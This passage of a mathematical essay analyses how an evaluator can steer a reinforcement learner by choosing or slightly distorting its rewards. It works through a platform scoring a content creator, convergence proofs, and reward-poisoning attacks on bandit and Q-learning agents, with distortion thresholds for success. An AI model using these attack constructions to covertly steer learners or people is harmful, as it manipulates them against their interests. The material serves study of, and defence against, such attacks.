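| 0.10 | 0.744 | 61% | 1.04 |
| 0.15 | 0.700 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.647 | 43% | 1.02 |

Exact indifference is the best target only when τ is 0.15. If the creator responds more strongly to differences in value, the platform should aim for a higher average score, because a small rise brings many more posts. A less sensitive creator keeps posting even for less than the outside option, so the platform can aim below 0.7.

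As τ approaches zero, the best target approaches 0.7 from above and the daily payoff approaches 2. At exactly 0.7, the payoff remains 1 because the creator posts on only half of all days. An evaluator facing a very sensitive learner should therefore aim slightly above 0.7, the point of indifference.

Jehiel and Satpathy find the same jump. In one example, the platform sells a good product worth 4 to the consumer and a bad one worth 0. The competitor's product is worth 3, and shopping elsewhere is worth 2.5. The platform's two products come up equally often, and each sale earns it 1. If the platform always promotes the good product and promotes the bad one 60 percent of the time, the promoted products are worth 2.5 on average, the same as shopping elsewhere. Very sensitive consumers then buy only half of what it promotes. If it promotes the bad product slightly less often, they buy nearly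 everything it promotes, and its profit nearly doubles. The consumer ends up with about 2.6 per purchase decision instead of the 3 available from the competitor.

When promotion is costly, the platform can again benefit from keeping consumers indifferent between the brand and its competitor. If each promotion costs the platform two-thirds, its best policy is to promote only the good product. The brand's learned value then settles at 3, equal to the competitor's, and consumers buy the bad product a third of the time even when the competitor is visible. These sales need no promotion, which compensates for the sales the platform gives up. The consumer's average payoff also returns to 3.

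### Can tracking beat a fixed rule against a softmax learner?

The figures in the table assume that the value stays at its target. Under a constant step size it keeps moving, and a platform might hope to earn more by moving it deliberately, for example by raising the creator's value and then letting it fall.

This cannot work in the long run against the creator in the example. At a learned value of Q, the creator takes 1/P(Q) = 1 + exp((0.7 − Q)/τ) days on average to make the next post. This function is convex, so when Q swings, the days lost at low values outweigh the days saved at high ones. The average score also equals the average learned value, q̄, by the average-feedback identity. The platform therefore earns at most V(q̄) per post and gets posts on at most a fraction P(q̄) of days, so its daily payoff cannot exceed P(q̄) V(q̄), which is at most 1.04 when τ is 0.1.

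Tracking can still help by keeping the creator's value steady. With α = 0.1, random runs of scores make that value swing, so a fixed lottery that averages 0.744 earns only about 0.94 a day. A rule that scores generously whenever the value falls below 0.749 and neutrally otherwise earns about 1.03. With α = 0.01, the fixed lottery already earns 1.03. So a fixed rule is nearly as good as any other when a softmax learner adjusts slowly, but tracking earns modestly more when the learner adjusts quickly.

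### When changing frames is costly

Changing the frame often may be expensive, for example if the platform has to retrain its moderators each time. With a fair coin, the frame changes on half of all posts, so if each change costs c, the platform pays c/2 per post on average, indefinitely.

Economists usually handle such costs by letting the player remember its last move. In *Repeated Games with Switching Costs* (2021), one player incurs a penalty for changing its action and can attain the value of the game with strategies that depend only on its own previous action. The paper also calls these strategies "stationary", but they are not fixed feedback rules as defined here, because the distribution of feedback for a given learner action can depend on the previous frame.

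Fathi proposes a learner-tracking policy with a band around the target. The platform uses one frame until the learned value leaves the band, then switches to the other until the value leaves on the opposite side. The band shrinks over time. Fathi claims that under this policy the learned value converges and the long-run frequency of switches goes to zero.

The example shows how both can happen. Suppose the step size is 1/n and the band at the nth post extends 1/√n on each side of 0.7. Each score differs from the learned value by about 0.3, so it moves the value by about 0.3/n. Crossing the band takes about 6.7√n posts. At the ten-thousandth post, the band extends only 0.01 on each side, but the platform changes frames only about once every 670 posts. By then it will have changed frames about 30 times, compared with about 5,000 under the coin toss.

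The payoff per post approaches 2, the same as without switching costs. Any rule that holds the value at 0.7 and keeps changing frames at a positive rate has a lower payoff, which is consistent with Fathi's claim that the band policy beats all such rules. The platform could get the same result without tracking by following a schedule of ever longer runs, because the learned value is the average of the scores.

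This depends on the step size shrinking. With a constant α of 0.1 and a band from 0.6 to 0.8, for instance, the platform has to keep changing frames about every seven posts, and more often if the band is narrower. It has to either keep making frequent changes or accept lasting swings in the creator's value.

### When the available frames change

The frames available to an evaluator may depend on outside circumstances. Suppose a quarter of posts fall in weak advertising periods, when the platform cannot give generous scores. In those periods its average score can be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, and at other times anywhere from 0 to 1. Its highest possible long-run average is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.85.

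Fathi's theorem for this case generalizes this calculation. The reachable set is the Minkowski average of the sets for each state. It contains every average the evaluator can form by picking one point from each state's set and weighting it by the share of time spent in that state. The theorem assumes that the states follow a Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the present one, and that the long-run shares are stable.

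In the example, the platform can still hold the value at 0.7 and earn 2 per post, because it needs to score half of all posts generously and can do that in the good periods. If weak periods covered exactly half of all posts, it would have to score every post in good periods generously and every post in weak periods neutrally. If weak periods covered more than half, it could not hold the value at 0.7.

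Long-run shares are a good guide only if the learner's memory is long compared with the periods and the learner does not distinguish between them. For a creator with α = 0.1, a weak period of fifty posts brings the learned value down to almost 0.4, whatever scores came before. A creator who learned a separate value for posting in weak periods would learn a value of at most 0.4 and would rarely post then, and the platform could not make up for this with generous scores at other times.

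### When actions share features

So far each action has had its own learned value. Many programs instead describe actions by features, such as a post's length or subject, and learn a weight for each feature. The value of an action is then the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. An update after one action changes the weights, and therefore the values of other actions that share its features.

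Suppose a creator also learns the value of the outside option, and the outside option's feature vector is half that of posting. Its learned value must then always be half that of posting, so no sequence of scores can bring both to 0.7. More generally, Fathi states that the evaluator cannot control the values of two actions independently if their feature vectors are collinear, meaning that one is a multiple of the other. He gives the exact requirement for independent control as a condition on the rank of the feature matrix.

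The values of actions can constrain one another even if no two feature vectors are collinear. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) gives an example with three actions, whose features are (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The true weights are (1, 1), so the actions are worth 1, 3 and 1. An attacker wants the learner to choose the first action almost always, but the total change it makes to the rewards must become negligible relative to the number of rounds as that number grows.

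The attacker must therefore leave the first action's reward of 1 almost unchanged, since the learner will keep receiving it. The features of the other two actions add up to (0, 4), which is four times the first action's features, so their learned values must add up to 4. At least one of them must be worth 2 or more, and the learner will prefer it to the first action. Without the third action, weights of (−2, 1) would solve the attacker's problem, keeping the first action's value at 1 and lowering the second's to 0.

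The obstacle is the limit on how much the evaluator can change the rewards. An evaluator that could change every reward permanently could teach the learner weights of (0, −1), which make the first action worth −1 and the other two −2. That case is closer to Fathi's setting, where the evaluator sets all the feedback and can change it without limit.

Wang and colleagues prove that an attack requiring little total change to the feedback is possible if and only if some set of weights, within a size bound, keeps the target action's reward unchanged and makes every other action's reward strictly lower. Such a set always exists when each action has its own separate weight. The condition applies to learners whose average regret goes to zero. When it fails, even LinUCB, a standard algorithm with no special defences, resists every such attack.

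*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends this condition to problems in which actions lead from one situation to another. It measures the largest gap that an attacker can create between the target action and its best rival in every situation that the target behaviour reaches. If that gap is positive, an attack can succeed with little total change to the rewards. If it is exactly zero, the paper counts the problem as resistant, because the learner has no reason to keep choosing the target action over its rival. The paper also tests the condition on more complex tasks by first learning linear features for them. The condition correctly separated the vulnerable cases from the resistant ones, but the guarantee covers only the learned linear version of each task and may not hold for the original.

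## Do the learner's values settle while the evaluator keeps going?

If the evaluator tosses a fair coin to choose between the neutral and generous scores, they average 0.7, but neither score equals 0.7, so every post moves the creator's learned value. Whether this movement dies out depends on the creator's step sizes and on whether the creator keeps posting. An evaluator can also keep the value moving on purpose.

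### Correcting an estimate from noisy observations

Stochastic approximation began in 1951, when the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro studied how to find a setting that gives a desired average result when every trial is noisy. For example, to find the dose of a drug at which half of all patients respond, their method lowers the dose after a response, raises it after a failure, and makes these changes smaller over time. The learner's update has the same form, with the learned value in place of the dose.

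The two conditions given earlier, that the step sizes have an infinite sum and their squares a finite one, come from Robbins and Monro. Suppose a creator breaks the first condition by using a step size of 1/(n + 1)² at the nth post. These step sizes add up to only about 0.64, and half of the starting error never goes away. If the learned value starts at 0.9 and every score is neutral, it settles at 0.65 instead of 0.4.

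### The average movement

Under a fixed feedback rule with average score q, each score is q plus a random remainder ξ that averages zero. The update then becomes

Qₙ₊₁ = Qₙ + αₙ(q − Qₙ) + αₙξₙ.

The difference q − Q is the mean drift, the direction in which the value moves on average. If the steps are small, many of them pass before Q changes much, and the random remainders largely cancel in the meantime. The path of Q then resembles the solution of a differential equation,

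dQ/dt = q − Q, which gives Q(t) = q + (Q(0) − q)e^(−t).

Time t in this equation is the sum of the step sizes used so far. With a step size of 1/n, t advances by about 2.3 between the tenth post and the hundredth, and by another 2.3 between the hundredth and the thousandth. A creator with a long history therefore needs far more posts to advance t by the same amount.

*Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin, 2005) credits this method to Ljung. The method replaces a question about a random process with an easier one about a smooth curve. Here every solution of the equation approaches q, which suggests that the learned value does too.

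### Proof that the value reaches the target

The proof follows the squared distance between the learned value and the target, Dₙ = (Qₙ − q)². Subtracting q from both sides of the update gives

Qₙ₊₁ − q = (1 − αₙ)(Qₙ − q) + αₙξₙ.

Squaring both sides gives

Dₙ₊₁ = (1 − αₙ)²Dₙ + 2αₙ(1 − αₙ)(Qₙ − q)ξₙ + αₙ²ξₙ².

Now take the average over the next score, given everything that has happened before it. The middle term vanishes because ξ averages zero whatever the past. The average of ξ² is the variance of the scores, σ². Since αₙ is at most 1, (1 − αₙ)² is at most 1 − αₙ, and therefore

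E[Dₙ₊₁ | past] ≤ Dₙ − αₙDₙ + αₙ²σ².

On average, the squared distance shrinks by at least αₙDₙ and grows by at most αₙ²σ². The Robbins–Siegmund theorem of 1971 applies to this kind of inequality. Suppose the average next value of a nonnegative quantity is at most its present value, minus a loss, plus a gain. If the gains have a finite sum, then with probability 1 the quantity converges to a finite limit and the losses also have a finite sum. The reason is similar to why total withdrawals from a bank account that cannot be overdrawn never exceed the opening balance plus total deposits.

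In this case the gains are αₙ²σ², and their sum is finite by the second Robbins–Monro condition. So Dₙ converges, and the sum of αₙDₙ is finite. If Dₙ converged to a positive number c, it would eventually stay above c/2, and the sum of αₙDₙ would be infinite because the step sizes sum to infinity. This is a contradiction, so Dₙ converges to zero and the learned value converges to q.

The Robbins–Siegmund theorem is also the standard result behind Fathi's central theorem in *The Mechanism of Manipulation*. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) states and proves a special case of Robbins–Siegmund in a form a computer can check, and uses it to prove that Q-learning converges.

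The condition on the squares is stronger than necessary when scores are bounded. Benaïm and colleagues give a weaker condition for bounded noise, under which step sizes with an infinite sum only have to shrink faster than 1/log n. For example, a step size of 1/√n fails the condition on the squares, but a creator who uses it still settles at the target. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Xie, 2025) proves convergence to a bounded set instead of a point when the gains in the inequality have an infinite sum but their squares have a finite sum.

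### How far the value wanders under a constant step size

With a constant α, the gain α²σ² is the same at every post, so neither version of the theorem applies. The squared distance instead settles at the average level where losses and gains balance. If v is the long-run variance of Q around the target, then v = (1 − α)²v + α²σ², and so

v = ασ²/(2 − α).

Under the coin toss, σ² is 0.09, so the learned value has a standard deviation of about 0.069 when α is 0.1 and about 0.021 when α is 0.01. If the platform mixes harsh and generous scores instead, σ² is 0.21 and the standard deviation for α = 0.1 rises to 0.105. A ban on neutral scores therefore makes each score riskier and the creator's estimate less steady.

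### The creator has to keep posting

In the proof, n is the number of posts, not days. If the creator stops after the twentieth post, the value stays where it is. The proof therefore shows only that the value settles at the target if the creator posts infinitely often.

A softmax creator meets this requirement. Under the coin toss, a value that starts above 0.4 cannot fall below 0.4, and at that value a creator with τ = 0.1 still posts on about 5 percent of days. A creator who is greedy except for occasional random exploration also meets the requirement, as long as the exploration does not fade too quickly. With a 1/t chance of exploring on day t, the creator explores infinitely often, but with a 1/t² chance, the creator eventually stops exploring.

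The step sizes used on posting days must also add up to infinity. Suppose the step size is one divided by the number of the day, and the creator posts only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The step sizes used then add up to only 2, so learning effectively stops even though the creator keeps posting. Jehiel and Satpathy avoid this problem by making the step size depend on how often the learner has chosen an option, so a long gap between choices does not make the next experience count for less.

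By Fathi's definition, a certainty trap lasts only "while engagement persists with positive frequency". His convex-hull condition does not guarantee that the learner will stay long enough to learn the target value.

### A greedy creator leaves

If a greedy creator never explores and uses a step size of 1/n, the learned value is the average of all scores. The creator posts as long as this average is at least 0.7. Under the coin toss, a generous score adds 0.3 to the running total of each score minus 0.7, and a neutral score subtracts 0.3. This total is a symmetric random walk, and the creator leaves the first time it drops below zero.

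A symmetric random walk drops below its starting point with probability 1, so the creator is certain to leave eventually. Half of all creators leave after their first post. About 8 percent are still posting after 100 posts, and about 0.8 percent after 10,000. But the average number of posts is infinite, because a few creators build up a large surplus early and stay for a very long time.

If the average score is above 0.7, the walk tends to rise and may never drop below zero. When the share of generous scores, p, is above one half, the chance that the creator never leaves is 1 − (1 − p)/p. The platform can raise this chance to 1 − ((1 − p)/p)^(k+1) by starting with k generous scores, because a creator who averages all scores never discounts the early ones.

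| Generous scores | Average score | Platform earns per post | Creator never leaves | Never leaves after 10 generous scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 2.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 55% | 0.73 | 1.80 | 18% | 89% |
| 60% | 0.76 | 1.60 | 33% | 99% |

The ten opening scores cost the platform its earnings on ten posts, but they permanently raise its chance of keeping the creator. With a fair coin, however, the platform still loses the creator even after this opening, because a symmetric random walk eventually uses up any surplus.

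A constant step size removes this protection, because the creator gradually forgets the opening scores. With α = 0.1, seven neutral scores in a row still drive any creator away. When 60 percent of scores are generous, such a run takes about 1,000 posts on average to appear. The creator usually leaves well before that, because a typical value of 0.76 falls below 0.7 after two neutral scores in a row.

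The same kind of lock-in can occur when nobody chooses the rewards. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) gives the classic example, in which a greedy learner tries each of two slot machines once. The better machine happens to pay 0 and the worse one pays 1, so the learner never returns to the better machine. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) proves that when the machines are close in value, the probability of such a failure can fall as slowly as one over the square root of the number of initial samples.

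A running average can stay close to its true mean forever with positive probability. This fact gives the platform its 33 percent chance in the table, and *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) relies on it too. In that paper, the learner gets stuck on an inferior "decoy" option because the decoy's average reward never drops far enough for the learner to try something else. In the platform's case, the stable average keeps the creator posting.

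An opponent can cause the lock-in deliberately. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) proves that the opponent of a greedy Q-learner in a repeated game can repeat one particular action until the values of all the learner's other actions fall below what the learner would earn by matching that action. This takes a finite number of repetitions, and the abandoned actions then keep their low values.

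### Tracking the value keeps the greedy creator

The learner-tracking rule described earlier prevents these unlucky runs by allowing a neutral score only when it would leave Q at 0.7 or above. For α = 0.1, a neutral score changes Q to 0.9Q + 0.04, so the platform can give one whenever Q is at least 0.7333. If Q starts at 0.7, the scores are:

| Post | Score | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generous | 0.7300 |
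| 2 | Generous | 0.7570 |
| 3 | Neutral | 0.7213 |
| 4 | Generous | 0.7492 |
| 5 | Neutral | 0.7143 |
| 6 | Generous | 0.7428 |
| 7 | Neutral | 0.7085 |
| 8 | Generous | 0.7377 |
| 9 | Neutral | 0.7039 |
| 10 | Generous | 0.7335 |
| 11 | Neutral | 0.7002 |

The value after the tenth post is barely high enough for another neutral score. After the eleventh it is almost back at 0.7, and the same sequence of scores begins again. Eleven updates multiply any small difference between one round and the next by 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31, so the pattern repeats indefinitely, with a lowest value of about 0.7003.

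This confirms the earlier figure of about 1.82 per post for the platform. The average score is 8/11, or about 0.727, slightly more than the outside option, because the value has to stay above 0.7 at every post, not just on average.

The platform can keep a learner with a smaller step size α by giving lower scores on average. Once the value is near the threshold, a generous score never takes it above 0.7 + 0.6α. By the average-feedback identity, the long-run average score has the same upper bound, so the platform earns at least 2 − 4α per post, or 1.96 when α = 0.01. If the step size is 1/n, the platform's earnings per post approach 2.

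The platform doesn't have to know the value exactly. If it is unsure, it can add a margin to its threshold, though it loses about 0.2 per post for each 0.03 it adds. If its estimate is off by more than the margin, a single neutral score can still drive the creator away.

Tracking is also valuable when the creator explores a little. Suppose the creator picks at random on 10 percent of days and acts greedily otherwise. The creator then posts on 95 percent of days when the value is at least 0.7, but on only 5 percent when it is lower. Under the coin toss with α = 0.1, half of all posts leave the value below 0.7, and the next post then takes 20 days on average. The value still hovers around the target, as the theory predicts, but the creator posts on fewer than one day in ten, and the platform earns about 0.19 a day, compared with about 1.73 under the tracking rule.

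### Evaluators that keep the value moving

An evaluator can also prevent the value from settling. Suppose the platform scores generously until the learned value reaches an upper threshold H, then neutrally until it drops to a lower threshold L, and then starts again. With a constant step size, each generous score shrinks the gap between Q and 1 by a factor of 1 − α. The number of posts needed to rise from L to H is therefore

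ln[(1 − L)/(1 − H)] / ln[1/(1 − α)],

and the number needed to fall from H to L is

ln[(H − 0.4)/(L − 0.4)] / ln[1/(1 − α)].

For L = 0.75, H = 0.9 and α = 0.1, these formulas give 8.7 posts for the rise and 3.4 for the fall. Because the platform can only give a whole number of scores, and the value slightly overshoots both thresholds, the platform repeats ten generous scores followed by four neutral ones. For α = 0.01, the rise takes about 91 posts and the fall about 36.

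With a step size of 1/n, each new score changes the average less, so successive rises take more and more posts, as do successive falls. If the average score is L after n posts, generous scoring raises it to H after n(1 − L)/(1 − H) posts in total. In the example, each rise multiplies the total number of posts by 2.5 and each fall by about 1.43. Starting at 0.75 after 100 posts, the platform scores generously until about post 250, neutrally until post 357, generously until post 893 and neutrally until post 1,276. The value keeps moving between L and H, but each full cycle takes about 3.6 times as many posts as the last.

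The step sizes in this case satisfy both Robbins–Monro conditions, which ensure that random noise dies out but don't prevent an evaluator from changing the average score. The platform doesn't need to track the creator, since it can follow a timetable of increasingly long phases.

The swings don't benefit this platform. The repeating pattern of ten generous and four neutral scores earns about 1.14 per post, much less than the 1.82 from the tracking rule that stays near 0.7. A steady lottery with the same average score would also earn 1.14. The evaluator in *The Bateson Game* gains from its learner's oscillation because it is rewarded directly for a mismatch between action and frame. The platform would need a similar incentive to gain from swings, such as higher sales of advice to creators whose scores have just fallen.

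### Where values can end up under any rule

When the evaluator may do anything, a single differential equation cannot describe the drift. Benaïm and colleagues use a differential inclusion instead, which gives a set of possible rates of change at each point. The platform can choose any average score from 0 to 1, so the inclusion for the creator's value is

dQ/dt ∈ [−Q, 1 − Q].

The evaluator can pick a different rate from this set at each moment, based on the date, the learner's value or anything else in the history. Benaïm and colleagues prove that a bounded process of this kind stays close to solutions of the inclusion in the long run if the step sizes shrink to zero but sum to infinity and any noise averages out. Here the platform's scores can be treated as its choices, so there is no separate noise to control.

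Their main theorem is that the limit set, which contains all the points that the process keeps returning to or approaching, must be "internally chain transitive". This means that any point in the set can be reached from any other by following solutions within the set for long stretches, with arbitrarily small jumps from one solution to the next. The process therefore cannot keep returning to a point if the dynamics, even with such jumps, never lead back to it.

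The theorem allows the limit set of the creator's single value to be either one point between 0 and 1 or a closed interval within that range, and the platform's rule determines which occurs. The coin toss produces the point 0.7, and the rule with two thresholds produces the interval from 0.75 to 0.9. The platform can produce any other point or interval between 0 and 1 in the same way, as long as the creator keeps posting.

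Inclusions also help with rules that change abruptly. Suppose the platform scores generously when the value is below 0.7 and neutrally otherwise. Just below 0.7 the drift is +0.3, and just above 0.7 it is −0.3. Because the drift is never zero, no solution of an ordinary differential equation stays at 0.7. The inclusion allows every drift from −0.3 to 0.3 at 0.7, including zero. All its solutions then lead to 0.7 and stay there, and the theorem implies that a creator with shrinking step sizes settles at 0.7 if they keep posting. The rapid switching has the same effect as the coin's half-and-half mixture.

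The method can also give guarantees to the learner. Benaïm and colleagues apply it to a prisoner's dilemma in which one player tracks both players' average payoffs. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The player tracking the averages cooperates whenever its average is ahead and defects whenever it is behind by more than δ. Whatever the opponent does, the opponent's lead in average payoff eventually stays between 0 and δ.

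Seeing each move first would not help the opponent, because the player's move is already predictable whenever the lead is outside this range. But the guarantee covers only the gap between the two averages, so an opponent that always defects can still keep both averages close to 1 when δ is small. The strategy also requires the learner to observe the other side's payoffs, and a creator usually cannot see what the platform earns from a post.

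### When the learner's own choices change the average

In the examples above, the platform decides the average score for posting. The average can also depend on the learner's own choices if the learner keeps one value for several options, like the online shopper who learns a single value for a whole brand. *Coarse Q-learning in Decision-Making* (Jehiel and Satpathy, 2024) introduced the general model, in which a softmax learner keeps one value per category. The environment is stationary, and nobody is trying to manipulate the learner.

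In their wine example, a diner values Bordeaux and Chianti as categories. A third of restaurants offer both, a third only Bordeaux and a third only Chianti. Where both are available, the Bordeaux is worth 2 and the Chianti 1. Where only one is available, it is worth z. If the diner picks Bordeaux with probability q when there is a choice, the average experience of each category is

Bordeaux: (2q + z)/(1 + q)

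Chianti: (1 − q + z)/(2 − q).

Suppose z is 11/3. Choosing Bordeaux more often adds experiences worth 2 to others worth 11/3, which lowers Bordeaux's average and weakens the diner's preference for it. A very sensitive diner ends up valuing both categories at 3 and chooses Bordeaux two-thirds of the time. The values settle there from any starting point, even though Bordeaux is better whenever the diner has a choice. Here the indifference results from how the diner groups experiences, whereas Fathi's evaluator has to create it by choosing its mixture.

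If z is 0, choosing a category more often raises its average, so an early preference reinforces itself. A sensitive diner can end up with values close to 1 for Bordeaux and 0 for Chianti, or close to 0 for Bordeaux and 0.5 for Chianti. In the second case, the diner nearly always picks Chianti, which is worth 1, over Bordeaux, which is worth 2. Jehiel and Satpathy prove that each stable outcome has a positive probability from any starting values, so a few early bottles can determine the long-run result. *Stochastic approximations of set-valued dynamical systems* (2009) studies convergence with positive probability for the wider class of processes that follow differential inclusions.

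Both patterns extend beyond this example. Suppose every category sometimes appears alone and competition links all the categories, directly or through others. If the payoffs categories give when they appear alone are high enough, learning leads to a single outcome, and very sensitive learners become indifferent between at least two competing categories. If these payoffs are low enough and every pair of categories sometimes competes, there are at least as many stable rankings as categories.

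With three categories, the values may never settle. In *Online Appendix for Coarse Q-learning*, Jehiel and Satpathy (2026) analyse an example based on rock, paper and scissors. Each single category and each pair appears a sixth of the time. In a pair, the category that wins under the usual rules gives a reward of 1 and the other gives −1. A category that appears alone gives a negative reward z.

The three categories are symmetric, so equal values are a steady state. If the learner starts to favour rock slightly, it chooses rock more often in pairs, where rock's average reward is 0. This raises the value of rock, because the average reward for rock alone is below 0. The learner also chooses paper less often against rock, where paper wins, so the value of paper falls, while the value of scissors rises. The advantage therefore passes from rock to scissors, then to paper and back to rock.

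These swings die out if the learner's choices are only weakly sensitive to values, but they grow once τ is below −3z/16, which is about 0.094 for z = −0.5. Jehiel and Satpathy prove that in a range of three-category problems, sufficiently sensitive learners cycle forever with probability 1, even though their step sizes shrink and they keep trying every category. They also prove that the values always converge when there are only two categories.

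## What can an evaluator achieve if it can distort rewards only a little?

So far the platform has set the creator's entire score. Suppose instead that the audience pays the creator, and the platform only displays the payments on a dashboard that the creator learns from. An essay earns 1 and a clip earns nothing. The platform wants the creator to make clips, but it can misstate each payment by at most Δ, perhaps because the creator would notice a larger error.

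The creator now also looks ahead. Full Q-learning keeps a value for every action a in every state s, where the state is whatever affects the rewards and what can happen next. If the learner takes action a in state s, receives the distorted reward r + δ and arrives in state s′, the update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + δ + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The maximum is over the actions a′ in the new state, and δ lies between −Δ and Δ. A reward that comes one step later is multiplied by the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

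Without distortion, the creator would learn the true values, written Q*. An essay is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. A clip is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the creator can go back to essays the next day. The platform has to overcome a gap of 1.

### Consistent falsification

Huang and Zhu study attackers that follow a fixed, deterministic feedback rule, so the same action in the same state always brings the same false reward. Huang and Zhu call these attacks "stealthy" because they are hard to detect. Their paper is about costs, but the results carry over to rewards.

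To the learner, consistent falsification looks like a different environment. Q-learning therefore still converges, to the values that would be correct if the false rewards were true. Let d be the largest difference between these values and the true ones. An action's value consists of its reward, which the attacker changes by at most Δ, and γ times the value of the next state, which differs by at most d. So d ≤ Δ + γd, and therefore

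d ≤ Δ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, a distortion can move a value by up to ten times its own size, because it recurs every day.

To reverse a gap of 1, the platform has to move at least one of the two values by 0.5 or more, which it cannot do if Δ is below 0.05. Huang and Zhu use the term "robust region" for the set of false rewards that are too close to the truth to produce the target policy.

They also show that consistent falsification produces the target policy if and only if each target action looks strictly better than every alternative, assuming the learner follows the target policy afterwards. In the example, the platform's best choice is to show 1 − Δ for essays and Δ for clips. Both kinds of post leave the creator with the same options the next day, so only that day's reward matters, and clips look better once Δ exceeds 0.5. This threshold is ten times the bound given by the robust region.

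In other cases it is exact. Suppose the creator's audience is either readers, who pay 1 for an essay and nothing for a clip, or viewers, who pay 1 for a clip and nothing for an essay. Posting an essay brings readers the next day, and posting a clip brings viewers. A creator who has readers again values an essay at 10 and a clip at 9. But if the platform adds Δ to every clip payment and subtracts Δ from every essay payment, it now needs a Δ just over 0.05 to make the creator post clips every day.

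The two cases differ in how much true reward the creator loses by switching to clips. With one audience, the creator loses 1 every day, a discounted total of 10. With two, the creator loses 1 only once, on the day the audience changes. Consistent falsification can make one policy look worse by at most Δ/(1 − γ) and another look better by the same amount. It therefore cannot lead the learner to a policy whose true discounted loss exceeds 2Δ/(1 − γ), which is equivalent to losing 2Δ every day. The minimum distortion is therefore 0.5 for a loss of 10 and 0.05 for a loss of 1. A platform limited to small distortions can still change what the creator does, but only where the creator loses little by changing.

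An attacker may be able to falsify rewards in only some states. Suppose the platform can misstate only what viewers pay. If it overstates each of their payments for clips by more than 1/9, a creator who has readers will switch to clips, even though the platform reports every payment from readers correctly. Huang and Zhu give a condition under which such an attacker can produce its target policy whatever the true rewards are. The condition depends only on γ and on how actions lead from state to state.

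To compute the smallest sufficient falsification, an attacker must know every true reward and every transition probability. Huang and Zhu call such an attacker omniscient. A real platform would have to estimate the rewards and probabilities.

*Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (Huang and Zhu, 2020) extends the analysis to temporal-difference learning, which estimates how good a given policy is instead of looking for a better one. The resulting error is again at most a constant times the size of the falsification. The attack's effect on this bound does not depend on λ, which controls how far each prediction error spreads back to earlier states.

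### Altering rewards to teach

Zhang and colleagues cite work on "policy teaching" from 2008 and 2009 among the precursors of reward poisoning. Their own methods can serve a teacher as well as an attacker, and they treat both teaching and attacking as control problems in which one party steers the learner's table of values.

The size of a change in rewards does not determine its effect. In the classical form of reward shaping, the teacher gives each state a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a long run of moves, the discounted additions cancel, leaving only −Φ at the starting state. Every policy from that state gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the same even when the additions are large.

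Suppose the teacher sets Φ to 0 for readers and 5 for viewers. A clip posted to readers then appears to earn 4.5, compared with 1 for an essay. But each later clip posted to viewers appears to earn 0.5 instead of 1, so the first clip is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, compared with 10 for an essay. This distortion of 4.5 leaves the creator's choice unchanged, even though a well-placed distortion of 0.06 reverses it in the same environment.

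### A limit on every strategy

An evaluator that tracks the learner could vary its distortions over time. Zhang and colleagues prove that the same bound still applies. Whatever the attacker does, the learned values eventually stay within the band

Q*(s, a) − Δ/(1 − γ) ≤ Q(s, a) ≤ Q*(s, a) + Δ/(1 − γ).

The proof compares the learner with two copies that take the same actions and reach the same states. One copy receives the true reward plus Δ at every step, and the other receives the true reward minus Δ. A higher reward or a higher value for the next state never lowers an updated value, so the original's values stay between those of the copies. Each copy faces consistent rewards, so the first copy's values converge to the top of the band and the second's to the bottom. The copies only approach these limits, so the original's values may fall outside the band by an amount that shrinks to zero.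 The proof requires the usual conditions on shrinking step sizes, and the learner must keep trying every action in every state.

Three thresholds follow. Let π*(s) be the best action in state s and π†(s) the set of actions the attacker wants there. The learner ends up with the best policy in every state if Δ is below

Δ₁ = (1 − γ)/2 × the smallest gap, over all states, between Q* for π*(s) and Q* for the next best action.

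The factor of one half arises because the attacker can lower the best action and raise its rival at the same time. The second threshold concerns a particular target policy:

Δ₂ = (1 − γ)/2 × the largest gap, over all states, between Q* for π*(s) and Q* for the best action in π†(s).

If Δ is below Δ₂, the attacker cannot establish its target policy, because it fails in at least one state. The learner may still not settle on the best policy. The third threshold guarantees that the attacker can succeed:

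Δ₃ equals (1 + γ)/2 times the largest gap in Q* between the best action outside π†(s) and the best action in π†(s), over all states s where the attacker has a preference.

If no such gap is positive, Δ₃ is zero. For any Δ above Δ₃, Zhang and colleagues construct a fixed rule under which the learner departs from the target policy in a finite number of rounds on average.

When the gap is 1, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are equal. The table compares them with Δ₃ and with the exact threshold for the creator with one audience.

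| γ | No strategy works below (Δ₁ = Δ₂) | Exact threshold, one audience | Zhang and colleagues' fixed rule works above (Δ₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.995 |

At γ = 0 the thresholds meet, because a learner that ignores the future compares only immediate rewards. As γ approaches 1, we can infer less from the thresholds about what happens between them.

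The upper threshold is too high because the fixed rule behind it uses more distortion than necessary. The rule raises the values of the target actions and lowers the others by equal amounts. For the creator with one audience, it brings both values to about 9.5 when Δ is 0.95. To keep them there, the platform has to show about 0.95 for either kind of post, so it adds 0.95 to clips but subtracts only 0.05 from essays. It would do better to split the distortion equally, showing about 0.5 for each and letting both values fall to about 5.

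Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Δ₃ is sufficient but not necessary, and that Huang and Zhu's method finds fixed rules that need less distortion. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues derive Δ₃ from their own condition for attacks and call it the "critical threshold". It cannot be critical in general, because with one audience and γ = 0.9, a fixed rule works with a distortion of 0.6, which is below Δ₃.

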